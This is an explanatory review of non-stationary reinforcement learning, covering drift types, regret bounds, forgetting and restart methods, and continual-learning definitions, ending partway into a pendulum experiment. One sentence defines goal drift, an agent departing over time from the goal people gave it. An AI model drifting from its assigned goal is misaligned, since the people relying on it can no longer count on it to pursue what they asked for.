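# Non-stationarity of agent strategies: why they degrade as environments change, and how agents adapt

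## What does it mean for a strategy to stop fitting its environment?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that assigns drivers to riders or a language model that books meetings through a calendar service. Its strategy, usually called a policy in the technical literature, is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. Engineers write some strategies by hand. Agents learn many others through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical score called the reward, and shift towards the actions that score higher. Either way, the strategy suits the conditions in which it was written or learned.

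Non-stationarity means that those conditions change over time. Roads close, tastes shift, machine parts wear out, and software interfaces change. A strategy that was once the best available can then become mediocre or harmful, even though the agent follows it exactly as before.

### The standard model and what it assumes

Most theory of the subject starts from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. At each step the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and R determines the reward. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The best strategy has the highest expected total reward,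 where theorists usually shrink rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay so that the total stays finite.

Stationarity is the further assumption that P and R do not depend on the date, so the same action in the same state has the same odds on day one and on day one thousand. This makes it reasonable to learn once and then stop. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this assumption, with discounted rewards and an unlimited horizon, there is always a best strategy that depends only on the current state and never has to change. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives checkers as an example. The rules do not change, so a program that has solved the game gains nothing from further learning. The paper otherwise argues that most deployed systems should never stop learning. It argues that stationarity rarely holds after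 deployment, and neither does the usual companion assumption that an agent can reset the world or revisit earlier states.

Dropping the assumption requires adding a time index. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes a sequence of decision processes, one for each time t, each with its own states, actions, transition function P_t, reward function R_t and rules for what the agent can observe. The environment is non-stationary if at least one component that matters for decisions differs between two times. This definition is broad enough to include a sensor that starts to read high or a change in the set of available actions.

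### Environment, best strategy, actual strategy

The environment, the best strategy for it, and the strategy the agent follows can all change, often separately.

An environment can change without changing which strategy is best. *Identifying the Best Arm in the Presence of Global Environment Shifts* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2024) studies a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") whose average rewards it does not know. In this version, an outside influence shifts every option's reward by the same amount, as rain might add ten minutes to every route across a city, so the best option stays the same. Even when the rewards shift by different amounts, the best option may not change. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) counts only the times a different option becomes best, because the rewards can change far more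 often than that. A large measured change in the environment is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a strategy has gone stale, meaning that it was right for earlier conditions but is wrong for present ones.

The best strategy can also change while the environment stays the same. Gazi and colleagues point out that this is normal when a task has a fixed end. For example, a courier with ten minutes left on the shift should refuse a long job that was worth taking in the morning, even though the roads and the pay are the same. Gazi and colleagues add that even a stationary world can look non-stationary to an agent that sees only part of it. If traffic lights run on a timer the courier cannot see, journey times will seem to change for no reason.

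An agent may also benefit from continually changing its strategy even when its environment stays the same. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver gave a small stationary problem on which an agent that kept adjusting could beat any algorithm that settles on one answer, and they showed the same effect in computer Go. Behdin and colleagues connect this result to agents that observe only part of the state.

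### Kinds of change

Researchers who work on data streams distinguish real drift, which changes the right answers, from virtual drift, which doesn't. Their standard problem is classification, in which inputs X arrive one after another and a model must attach the correct label y to each. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) defines real drift as a change in the correct label for inputs the model has already met. It defines virtual drift as a change in the mix of inputs, perhaps to include a region the model has never seen, that leaves every old answer correct. Early papers used "virtual drift" for any change in the inputs that forces an update. Later ones used it for changes in how often labels occur, or in what the inputs for each label look like, that leave the link from input to label intact. The guide's definition carries over best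 to agents because it depends on whether new conditions contradict what the learner knows or only extend it.

For an agent, the right action takes the place of the correct label. A courier who wins a contract in a new suburb faces virtual drift, because the trips change but the right route for any given trip does not. If a familiar street becomes one-way, that is real drift, because the right route itself changes. Virtual drift can still make a strategy perform worse. If deliveries start to concentrate in a district that the courier used to visit once a month, a rough rule that was good enough for rare trips now wastes time every day, even though the district hasn't changed.

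A learner gains nothing by forgetting old knowledge under virtual drift, because that knowledge is still true, but it should discard the old answer under real drift, because that answer is now wrong. When both happen together, a single policy of remembering or forgetting everything works badly.

Changes also differ in timing. Cossu and colleagues distinguish four types: abrupt drift, which happens at once; gradual drift, in which old and new conditions overlap for a while; incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages; and recurring drift, in which earlier conditions return. Bandit theory mostly uses two categories. According to *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), it assumes either slow change with a cap on the total amount, or sudden shifts at unknown times with stable periods between them. Research on agents that learn continually has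 tended to focus on sudden shifts, typically a sequence of separate tasks. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) instead models continuous change, with a hidden quantity that alters the dynamics slightly at every step, for example by following a noisy sine wave.

When conditions recur, older evidence can be more useful than recent evidence. When snow returns, for example, last January's journey times are a better guide than July's. Run and Ding therefore judge a piece of past experience by whether using it improves decisions now, compared with ignoring it, rather than by its age or past success. They also ask how visible a change is to the agent, since an unannounced change takes more work to identify than an announced one.

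### Where the change comes from

Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change that an agent can meet after deployment.

A strategy can stop fitting because the agent's own actions change its environment, as when a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one sort of content shifts what its users like. Outside factors such as seasons, markets, regulation or ageing hardware can also change the dynamics. Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement all day faces a non-stationary problem, because wear in its joints reduces its accuracy. Goals can change as well. When the people in charge revise their priorities or tighten a safety limit, the reward function R changes even if the transition dynamics P do not, and behaviour that was previously rewarded may be penalised. Finally, no finite training period covers every situation, so the agent may meet new ones, including rare and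 very damaging events that it had wrongly treated as impossible.

Novelty fits a little awkwardly in that list. When a flood that was always possible finally comes, the agent's experience changes but the environment doesn't, so this is closer to virtual drift. An older scheme, in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), covers only changes in the environment and sorts them by scope and driver. Scope is which elements vary (states, actions, rewards, transitions, observations). The driver is passive if change happens regardless of what the agent does, active if the agent's behaviour causes it, and hybrid if both apply. The four sources are more practical for someone who has to keep a system running, because from inside the system a first flood and a changed climate both look like a strategy that has stopped working.

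### A courier with two routes

A small example shows how a sensible learner can fail. A courier has driven route A 1,000 times, averaging 20 minutes, while route B takes 30 minutes. The courier keeps an estimate for each route and always drives the one with the lower estimate. Roadworks then permanently slow route A to 40 minutes.

How soon the courier switches depends on how the estimate moves. Most simple learners use the same update:

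new estimate = old estimate + step × (latest time − old estimate)

A learner that averages all its trips uses a step size of one divided by the number of trips so far. By the 1,001st trip, the step size is about a thousandth, so each 40-minute trip barely changes the estimate. After n slow trips, its estimate for A is (1,000 × 20 + n × 40) / (1,000 + n), which reaches 30 only when n is 1,000. A learner with a constant step size of one tenth closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and 40 on each slow trip. Its estimate after n slow trips is 40 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ, which passes 30 on the seventh trip.

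| Slow trips on route A | Estimate, averaging all trips | Estimate, constant step of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 25.4 |
| 7 | 20.1 | 30.4 (switches to B) |
| 100 | 21.8 | |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | |

Each slow trip takes 10 minutes longer than route B. The constant-step learner loses 70 minutes before it switches, and the averaging learner loses 10,000 minutes, or nearly 167 hours. With these numbers, the averaging learner needs as many slow trips to switch as it made fast trips on route A before the roadworks. If it had made only 50, it would have switched after 50 slow trips.

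Forgetting quickly also makes an estimate noisier. The constant-step estimate is about as noisy as an average over 19 trips, however many thousand the courier has made. Suppose the roadworks never happen, but a burst water main makes one trip on route A take 130 minutes. The average rises from 20 to 20.1, but the constant-step estimate jumps to 31 and the courier switches to B. The estimate for A can change only when the courier drives A, so it stays at 31 and the courier never returns to the better route.

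Now suppose route A still takes 20 minutes, but a new bridge cuts route B from 30 to 10. Neither learner reacts, because the courier never drives B and so never corrects the stored estimate of 30. Journey times on A don't change, so a monitor tracking them would detect no problem. The courier can discover the improvement only by exploring, which means occasionally taking the route that looks worse. Taking B once every twenty trips would add half a minute per trip on average before the bridge opens. After it opens, a constant-step learner needs seven trips on B, or about 140 trips in all, for its estimate of B to fall below 20. From then on, it saves 10 minutes on nearly every journey.

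### Early success and invisible losses

The courier is slow to adapt because it keeps a running average. Language-model agents do not, yet a long run of success slows them too. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete one, three or ten similar tasks with a simple software service, then changed one detail of the service without warning. For instance, a calendar might rename its "attendees" field to "guests" but still accept requests in the old form, ignoring the names in them. Success on the next task was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. When nothing had changed, it stayed at 97–100%. As experience grew, the share of agents that looked at the documentation before acting fell from 4% to zero. The services were small and artificial, and only one detail changed at a time, so the percentages will not transfer to real software. The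 comparison is still clean, because the tasks were the same and only the agents' experience differed.

People also suffer hidden losses. When a strike closed parts of the London Underground, many commuters had to try other routes, and *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, by Larcom, Rauch and Willems, found that the strike had lasting effects on how they travelled. A significant fraction had not been using their best route. The better route had probably always been available, so this is evidence of missing exploration more than of a changing world, but the courier with the new bridge is in the same position. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that poor information was part of the cause.

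An agent can also explore and still miss a change if its picture of the environment leaves out the part that changed. In 36.3% of eligible episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents in changing environments, agents gave identical assessments before and after a change. For one model, GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studied agents working at a computer's command line and found that recognising something new did not by itself distinguish agents that adapted well from those that adapted badly. To adapt well, agents also had to work out what had changed and revise their plans.

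### Four failures that look alike

Several different faults can cause the same drop in score, and they need different fixes. A strategy is stale when conditions have changed and it no longer fits them, as when the courier keeps driving route A despite the roadworks. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities through training on new data, as if learning the suburbs had made the courier forget the city centre. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn from new data, as if the courier's estimates hardly changed however long the trips took. Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the goal people gave it, as when a courier hired to deliver quickly starts choosing routes for the scenery.

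## How well can any agent do when the environment keeps changing?

An agent in a changing environment will always lose some reward, because it learns of each change only through its own results. Theorists have worked out the smallest worst-case loss any agent can achieve and which methods come close to it. They began with bandits and later extended the results to Markov decision processes.

### Measuring the loss and the change

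Suppose an agent makes T choices, one per round, among K options. Each option k pays a reward between 0 and 1, with an average of μ_t(k) in round t, and the agent sees only the reward of the option it picks. Dynamic regret is the reward the agent loses compared with always picking the option that is best at that moment:

dynamic regret = sum over t = 1 to T of [ highest μ_t(k) among all options − μ_t(option picked) ]

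In the roadworks example, the courier with the constant step size had a dynamic regret of 70 minutes. An older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the best single option held from start to finish. That is a weak standard when the environment changes. If two options give rewards of 1 and 0, and the rewards swap halfway through, either option held throughout earns half of the available reward, so an agent with zero static regret may be missing the other half.

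No agent can promise much if rewards may change without limit, so the theory needs a cap. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, proposed one called the variation budget, written V here. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, then applied it to bandits:

sum over t = 1 to T − 1 of [ largest |μ_{t+1}(k) − μ_t(k)| among all options ] ≤ V

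If one option's average falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the fall uses up 0.3 of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a year. The budget limits only the total amount of change, not when the changes happen, how many there are or which options they affect.

### Deriving the basic rate

In a stationary environment, the unavoidable loss over T rounds grows like √T. The noise in an average of n results shrinks like 1/√n, so an agent needs about 1/ε² tries to tell apart two options whose averages differ by ε. In T rounds, it therefore cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1/√T. If the options differ by about that much, an agent that picks the worse one every round loses about T × 1/√T = √T in total.

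Besbes and colleagues constructed an environment that is as hard for the agent as possible within the budget, to find how much the agent loses when the environment changes. The argument below leaves out constants and the number of options.

The T rounds fall into blocks of length H. Within each block, the average rewards are fixed, at 1/2 + ε for one option and 1/2 for all the others. The better option is chosen again at random at the start of each block, so nothing learned in earlier blocks helps to find it.

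The largest gap that the agent can't reliably detect before a block ends is about ε = 1/√H. With this gap, the agent spends a good part of the block on wrong options and loses about H × ε = √H. Over T/H blocks, the total loss is about (T/H) × √H = T/√H, which grows as the blocks get shorter.

The budget stops the blocks from getting too short. Each new block can move an average by ε, so the whole run uses up (T/H) × ε = T/H^(3/2). This must not exceed V, which means that H can be no smaller than (T/V)^(2/3). Putting that value into T/√H gives

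unavoidable dynamic regret ≈ V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With K options, the full result is (K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so having eight times as many options doubles the loss. The numbers below are for a million rounds and ignore constants.

| T = 1,000,000 | Stationary | V = 1 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block length H | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Number of blocks | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Gap ε between options | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
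| Loss per block | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Total dynamic regret | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A budget of 1 raises the worst-case loss tenfold, even though it is small enough for a single option to use up by going once from always giving a reward to never giving one. The worst case is a hundred changes of 0.01, each too small for the agent to pin down before the next one arrives. An agent would quickly notice that one large drop if it was using the option.

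Under this formula, if V is fixed, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, though more slowly than in a stationary environment. If V grows in proportion to T, the average loss doesn't shrink, and more experience stops helping. Many real systems are probably closer to this second case, since a service that runs for twice as long will usually see about twice as much change. At a steady change of 0.001 per round, the worst-case loss stays around 0.1 per round however long the agent runs.

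### Three ways to forget

An agent can come close to this limit by discarding old data at the right speed. The simplest method is to erase what the agent has learned and restart. Besbes and colleagues did this every H rounds with Exp3, an algorithm that gives each option a weight, raises the weight when the option gives a high reward, and picks at random according to the weights.

Restarting every H rounds causes two kinds of loss. The agent must relearn in each block, which adds a loss of about √H per block, or T/√H overall. It also treats the environment as fixed within each block, and ignoring the drift adds a loss of at most about H × V over the whole run. Longer blocks reduce the loss from relearning but increase the loss from drift. The two are equal when H is (T/V)^(2/3), the same block length as in the worst-case construction. The total then matches the unavoidable loss, apart from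 constants and a small factor that depends on the number of options.

In simulations with two options whose average rewards rose and fell in opposite waves, regret grew roughly as T^0.70 with a fixed budget of V = 3, close to the predicted T^0.67. The fit was looser when the budget grew with the horizon. For V = 3√T, regret grew as T^0.92, compared with the predicted T^0.83. The fixed-budget runs lasted at most 40,000 rounds. If the growing-budget runs were similar in length, they may have been too short to show the long-run rate.

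A sliding window is a smoother way to forget. The agent keeps its latest w results and drops the oldest one each round. Discounting is smoother still. Each round, the agent multiplies the weight of every old result by a constant slightly below 1. The courier with a step size of one tenth was discounting with a constant of 0.9.

Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, combined each of restarts, windows and discounts with UCB (upper confidence bound). Under UCB, the agent picks the option with the highest plausible reward, which favours options it has tried too little to judge. All three combinations reached the best possible order of worst-case regret. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer one of them, so the choice can depend on practical matters such as memory. A window has to store w results, while discounting needs only a few running totals.

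In a linear bandit, each option has a list of features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, so trying one option also teaches the agent about others. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) analysed a sliding window for this case and reported the same V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rate. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) identified an error in the proof, which three later papers had repeated, and gave counterexamples to the faulty step. The repaired proof supports only V^(1/4) × T^(3/4). For a million rounds and V = 1, that is about 31,600 instead of 10,000. The correction weakens the proven guarantees for windows and discounts in linear bandits, but it doesn't show that these methods perform any worse.

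### When nobody knows the budget

All of these methods need a forgetting speed, and the right speed depends on V, which operators rarely know in advance. In the following example, forgetting too fast is the safer error. Suppose an engineer expects V = 1 and restarts the agent every 10,000 rounds, but V is really 1,000. The agent then loses 10,000 to relearning and up to 10,000,000 to ignored drift. That is more than all the reward available in a million rounds, so the guarantee is useless. If the engineer instead restarts every 100 rounds when V is only 1, the total loss is about 100,000, which is ten times more than necessary but still a useful guarantee.

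One solution is to let the agent learn how quickly to forget old data. Cheung and colleagues' version, bandit-over-bandit, divides the run into blocks and uses a second, higher-level bandit to pick a window length from a set at the start of each block. A fresh copy of the ordinary learner uses that window, and its total reward for the block serves as the higher-level bandit's reward for the choice. Because the higher-level bandit gets only one piece of feedback per block, the best linear-bandit version has an added loss of about T^(3/4) over T rounds, or 31,600 in a million rounds.

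In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) removed that extra loss in most of the settings they studied. Their method, MASTER, wraps almost any UCB-style learner designed for stationary conditions. It starts many copies of the learner at random times, each with a planned lifetime, and always follows the active copy with the shortest lifetime. Short-lived copies detect large changes quickly, while long-lived copies collect enough data to reveal small ones. If the rewards are much higher or lower than a stationary environment would allow, the environment has probably changed, so MASTER starts again.

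Without knowing how much or how often the environment changes, MASTER achieves whichever of these is smaller:

√(L × T) or V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Here L is the number of stable periods. The √(L × T) figure matters when changes are few but large. With ten stable periods in a million rounds, it is about 3,200. According to Wei and Luo, earlier methods with a fixed restart interval, window or discount could guarantee at best L^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in problems more complex than simple bandits, even when their designers knew L. In the same example, that is about 21,500.

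These figures leave out constants, and for MASTER the constants are large. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) sets out the error margin in the method's analysis, which for an average over t rounds is at least

6 × (log₂ T + 1) × log(T/δ) / √t

where δ is a small allowed probability of error. With T = 1,000,000 and δ = 1/T, the margin is about 3.5 even after the full million rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no gap between expected and actual reward can ever be that large, and a test that waits for one will never go off. The margin falls below 1 only in runs of roughly 30 million rounds. In anything shorter, MASTER with these settings would never detect a change and would simply follow its random schedule of fresh copies. The guarantee is correct, but it describes runs much longer than most applications will have.

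### Why multi-step environments are harder

In a Markov decision process, both the rewards and the odds of moving between states can change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, therefore used two budgets:

B_r = sum over t of [ largest |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)| among all states s and actions a ]

B_p = sum over t of [ largest total change in the next-state probabilities P_t(· | s, a) among all s and a ]

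The definition of dynamic regret also needs care, because a bad move now can leave the agent in a poor position later. One definition starts with the highest long-run average reward possible if the conditions at time t lasted forever. Dynamic regret is the sum of these averages over all t, minus the total reward the agent expects to collect. When a task comes in separate episodes, dynamic regret is simply the difference in reward between the best strategy for each episode and the agent's strategy, added up over all episodes.

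Cheung and colleagues showed that reusing the sliding window here can perform badly. Their example has two states, which we can picture as two rooms. Each room has two doors to the other, one open and one locked, so an agent that knows which is open can always cross in one step. Every 100 steps, the open and locked doors swap.

An unlucky agent can keep choosing locked doors over 400 steps. It pushes a locked door for the first 100 steps, then gets through that door when the doors swap. In the second room, it pushes a locked door for the next 99 steps. When the doors swap again, the agent switches to the other door at the same moment, so it faces a locked door for 100 more steps. After the last swap, it gets through and returns to the first room, where it pushes the door it hasn't tried before, which is now locked.

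The agent's records show one door in each room that opened once in 101 attempts and another that never opened in 99. Each record is accurate, but together they suggest that crossing takes about 100 attempts, when at every moment it took only one. An agent that believes this has little reason to go to the other room, even if all the reward is there. This mistake can't happen in a bandit problem, because every option is always available. In a multi-step environment, averaging over a window in which conditions changed can produce a model of the environment that was never true.

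Cheung and colleagues address this by making the agent more optimistic. Standard methods already consider a range of models that fit the data and act on the most favourable one. Cheung and colleagues widened the range for the movement probabilities by η. If the agent in the example allowed another ten percentage points for each door, it would expect to get through in about nine attempts and would have a reason to try.

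The proof considers two cases. If the true current probabilities fall inside the widened range, the agent's plan is close to good enough. If they fall outside it, the environment must have changed by more than η within the window, which the budget B_p allows only a limited number of times. Optimism sometimes leads the agent to pursue possibilities that aren't real, so η must not be too large. The resulting regret bound grows as T^(3/4). Another version of the algorithm tunes both the window and η without knowing the budgets, in the same way as bandit-over-bandit.

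Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, improved the rate to T^(2/3) for tasks in episodes. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, builds no model of how the environment moves. It directly estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, resets all these estimates to their highest possible value on a fixed schedule, and adds a bonus that allows for drift between resets. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than

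(S × A × V)^(1/3) × (episode length)^(2/3) × T^(2/3)

with S states, A actions, and V now covering changes in both rewards and movement. The exponents of V and T are the same as for bandits, but the size of the problem now multiplies the loss. Take a small problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and episodes of ten steps. For a million steps and V = 1, the formula gives 100 times the bandit figure of 10,000, which is a million and equals all the reward available. Constants aside, an agent that treats every state as unrelated to every other has no useful worst-case guarantee at that scale. Agents that work in large environments do so because those environments have structure they can exploit.

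### Choosing when to restart

A fixed restart schedule sometimes wipes out a strategy that was working well. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to make RestartQ-UCB less wasteful. A partial restart raises each estimate only as far as the variation budget allows, so the agent keeps some of what it learned. An adaptive restart happens only when it looks worthwhile. A selective restart changes only the estimates that the latest surprise affects.

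The adaptive rule compares the reward expected from carrying on with the reward expected from restarting. The agent records its reward per window of episodes while it was learning, its best reward in any window, and its current reward per window. Suppose these are 40, 100 and 80. With n windows left, carrying on should bring in 80n, while restarting should bring in 40 in the first window and 100 in each later one. Restarting is better only if more than three windows remain, so near the end of a run the agent should keep a somewhat outdated strategy.

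The experiments used a small random environment and one designed to be hard to explore. Compared with scheduled restarts, adaptive and partial restarts together reduced dynamic regret by 74% in the random environment and by 45% in the hard one with abrupt changes. Selective restarts, combined with a different base algorithm, reduced it by 91% in the hard environment.

The evidence is thin, covering only two kinds of environment with five runs per trial. Partial restarts also require knowing the variation budget, and selective restarts began to fall behind after some thousands of episodes. The adaptive rule uses only the agent's own reward, so it would miss the new bridge that made the courier's other route faster. More general change detectors have the same problem. Nonaka and colleagues suggest combining adaptive restarts with occasional scheduled ones, which would limit the damage when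 the rule fails to trigger.

### The cost of working out a new strategy

In the results so far, the agent loses reward because it doesn't know what has changed. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) asked how much computing an agent needs even when it knows exactly what has changed. They took a solved Markov decision process and changed it as little as possible, moving some probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state.

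In the worst case, updating the value of the best strategy after a small change takes time almost proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps. For a million states, ten actions and a hundred steps, that is around a billion operations, about as many as starting over. Even a rough answer, such as whether the best strategy can collect a quarter of the maximum reward or only a hundredth, takes just as long. This is because a small change can affect decisions far from it. If one bridge near the end of a journey closes, the right turn may be different at almost every earlier junction.

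The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that certain logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. It is also a worst-case result, and many real changes have only local effects. Still, it supports the common practice of restarting learning once enough change has built up. Papadimitriou and Peng note that several learning methods do this, and that it may be better than trying to patch the old solution.

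Adding a new action is much easier to handle. The work needed depends on the number of steps and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. A new action can never make the best strategy worse, so values never fall. In the earlier terms, adding an action is closer to virtual drift than to real drift.

### When change does not make learning harder

The bounds describe the hardest environment that fits the budget, and a real one may be much easier. Changes that leave the best option in place, or that bring back conditions the agent remembers, count toward the budget but may barely reduce the agent's performance.

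Real deployments can also be harsher than the theory assumes. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone apps that learn when to send people health prompts. In the bandit model, a badly chosen prompt slightly reduces the reward and the next round follows as usual, but a real user may delete the app, which ends the rounds altogether. New technology can also change which variables an app measures, and a budget defined over a fixed set of states and actions doesn't cover such changes.

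Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) point out in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* that dynamic regret can make a perfect agent look bad. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and another has a chance of reward that is redrawn every round as either 0 or 1, with equal odds. The second option's average changes in about half of all rounds, which uses up a variation budget of about 500,000 over a million rounds, so the environment counts as highly non-stationary. But past results don't help predict the next draw, so the agent can only treat the second option as having a 50% chance of reward. The best it can do is pick the first option every round, for an average reward of 0.8.

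Dynamic regret compares this agent with an oracle that sees each draw in advance and earns 0.9. The agent therefore has a regret of 100,000 over a million rounds, even though no agent could do better. A benchmark can also be too easy. If the second option changes very rarely, a good agent learns which state the option is in and earns close to 0.9. Weak regret, another common measure, compares the agent with the best fixed choice given only the starting odds. That choice earns 0.8, so the agent appears to beat the benchmark by a wide margin.

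Liu and colleagues therefore define non-stationarity by what the agent can experience. A bandit is stationary if any given sequence of choices produces rewards with the same distribution, regardless of the rounds in which the agent makes those choices. By this definition, the coin-like option is stationary no matter how much its hidden average moves. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) used a similar definition, under which reordering the rounds must not change the joint distribution of all the rewards. The newer definition ignores links between the rewards of different options in the same round, because an agent that sees only one reward per round can't observe them.

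The choice of definition affects how agents behave. Thompson sampling, a popular method, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Versions of it for changing environments try to track each option's current hidden average. In the coin example, there is always a 50% chance that the second option's hidden average is 1, so these versions pick it at least half the time. Each of those picks earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.8. Over a million rounds, the agent loses at least 150,000 in reward by tracking changes it could never have used.

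## Does a frozen strategy decay, and does continued learning do better?

The regret bounds apply to agents that keep learning, but most deployed agents don't. Engineers usually train a strategy, freeze it, release it, and retrain when its results get too poor, a practice Behdin and colleagues call "train-then-fix". AlphaGo was frozen when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and so were the controllers that steered stratospheric balloons and shaped the plasma in a fusion device. Freezing worked in cases like these because the environment was stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was short or narrow.

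### When the best agents never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. It is difficult to define exactly what it means for an agent to stop.

The definition treats an agent as any rule that maps its history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far, to an action or to odds over actions. The designer picks a set of base strategies, called the basis, such as all the strategies a particular neural network can represent, one for each setting of its weights. A learning rule then selects a member of the basis after each new experience, as training selects new weights. An agent has stopped learning if it behaves like one member of the basis forever after. If even one history that could really occur would lead it to stop learning, it is not a continual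 learner. A problem is continual if every agent with the highest possible performance is a continual learner. No member of the basis can be optimal in such a problem, because an agent that used it from the start would achieve the highest possible performance without ever learning.

Suppose the courier has to tell each customer how long a delivery will take. Deliveries always take 10 minutes north of the river and 30 minutes south of it. The courier alternates between 100 trips on one side and 100 on the other. The basis contains every strategy of always quoting the same number. Any number from 10 to 30 is wrong by 10 minutes on average. A courier that keeps correcting its number with a step size of one tenth is wrong by about 2 minutes on average, because its error starts at 20 minutes after each crossing and shrinks by a tenth with every trip. The best courier switches between 10 and 30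 at each crossing and is never wrong. It never settles on one number, so the problem is continual even though nothing about the city changes.

The benefit depends on how long conditions last. If the courier crosses the river every 10 trips, the constant-step learner's average error rises to 9.7 minutes, hardly better than always quoting 20 minutes.

If the courier can store two numbers, one for each side of the river, the basis includes the strategy "10 in the north, 30 in the south", which is perfect and never has to change. The problem is then no longer continual, even though the city, the trips and the best courier's quotes are the same.

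Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of basis. They argue that the definition is still meaningful. They suspect that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary point of reference, and they add that memory, computing power and network design limit which bases are available in practice. The practical argument is stronger, but it means that nobody can call a problem continual without saying what kind of agent will face it.

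Abel and colleagues also ran a small experiment with ten grid worlds that differed in their walls and rewards. At each time step, the world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another, and the agent could not see which one it was in. Over 250 runs, a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 collected more reward than one whose step size shrank to zero. They call this result unsurprising, and the problem is the same as the courier's with the roadworks. The basis contained no strategy that could identify the current world and use a stored plan for it.

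### A world bigger than the agent

Abel and colleagues also replace the Markov decision process with a more general model, which Behdin and colleagues call the history process. The environment is a function e(h, a) that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the whole history h and the latest action a. It needs no separate time index because the length of the history already gives the time. If roadworks begin after trip 1,000, the same function gives different probabilities for histories longer than 1,000 trips.

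Because its history grows with every step, the agent never faces exactly the same situation twice, and in practice it has to act on a compressed summary of that history. Many proofs that a learning method will converge rely on the Markov property, and Behdin and colleagues warn that these guarantees no longer hold without it.

The Big World Hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, gives a reason to expect that most real problems are continual. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so no agent can represent the best strategy for all of it. Like the courier with room for one number, an agent does better to use its limited capacity for current conditions and keep updating. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed have since founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn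 continually from their own experience.

The hypothesis is hard to test because any simulated world is small enough for some agent to master. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two requirements for a good test environment. Extra capacity must keep improving an agent's performance without diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size must never stop learning.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, tried to derive the hypothesis mathematically. Earlier work had limited the agent by hand, for instance by capping its memory. Such limits are arbitrary and restrict the gains from building a larger agent. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as a finite part of an unlimited environment, so the environment stays larger however much the agent grows. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns black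 or white depending on its eight neighbours.

In this setting, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal only under a particular objective, which Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity. It rewards an agent for seeking new experiences that it can predict only by learning, so it penalises an agent that stops. The result about limited capacity applies to every agent of this kind, but the result about never stopping learning does not carry over to a courier who earns money by delivering parcels.

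### Freezing strategies on purpose

Behdin and colleagues built a direct test called the Rusting Pendulum. An agent swings a hinged rod upright and holds it there by applying a turning force at the hinge. It observes the rod's position and speed, and scores higher the closer the rod is to upright and still. Friction in the hinge grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed in the run, and the agent cannot measure it directly.

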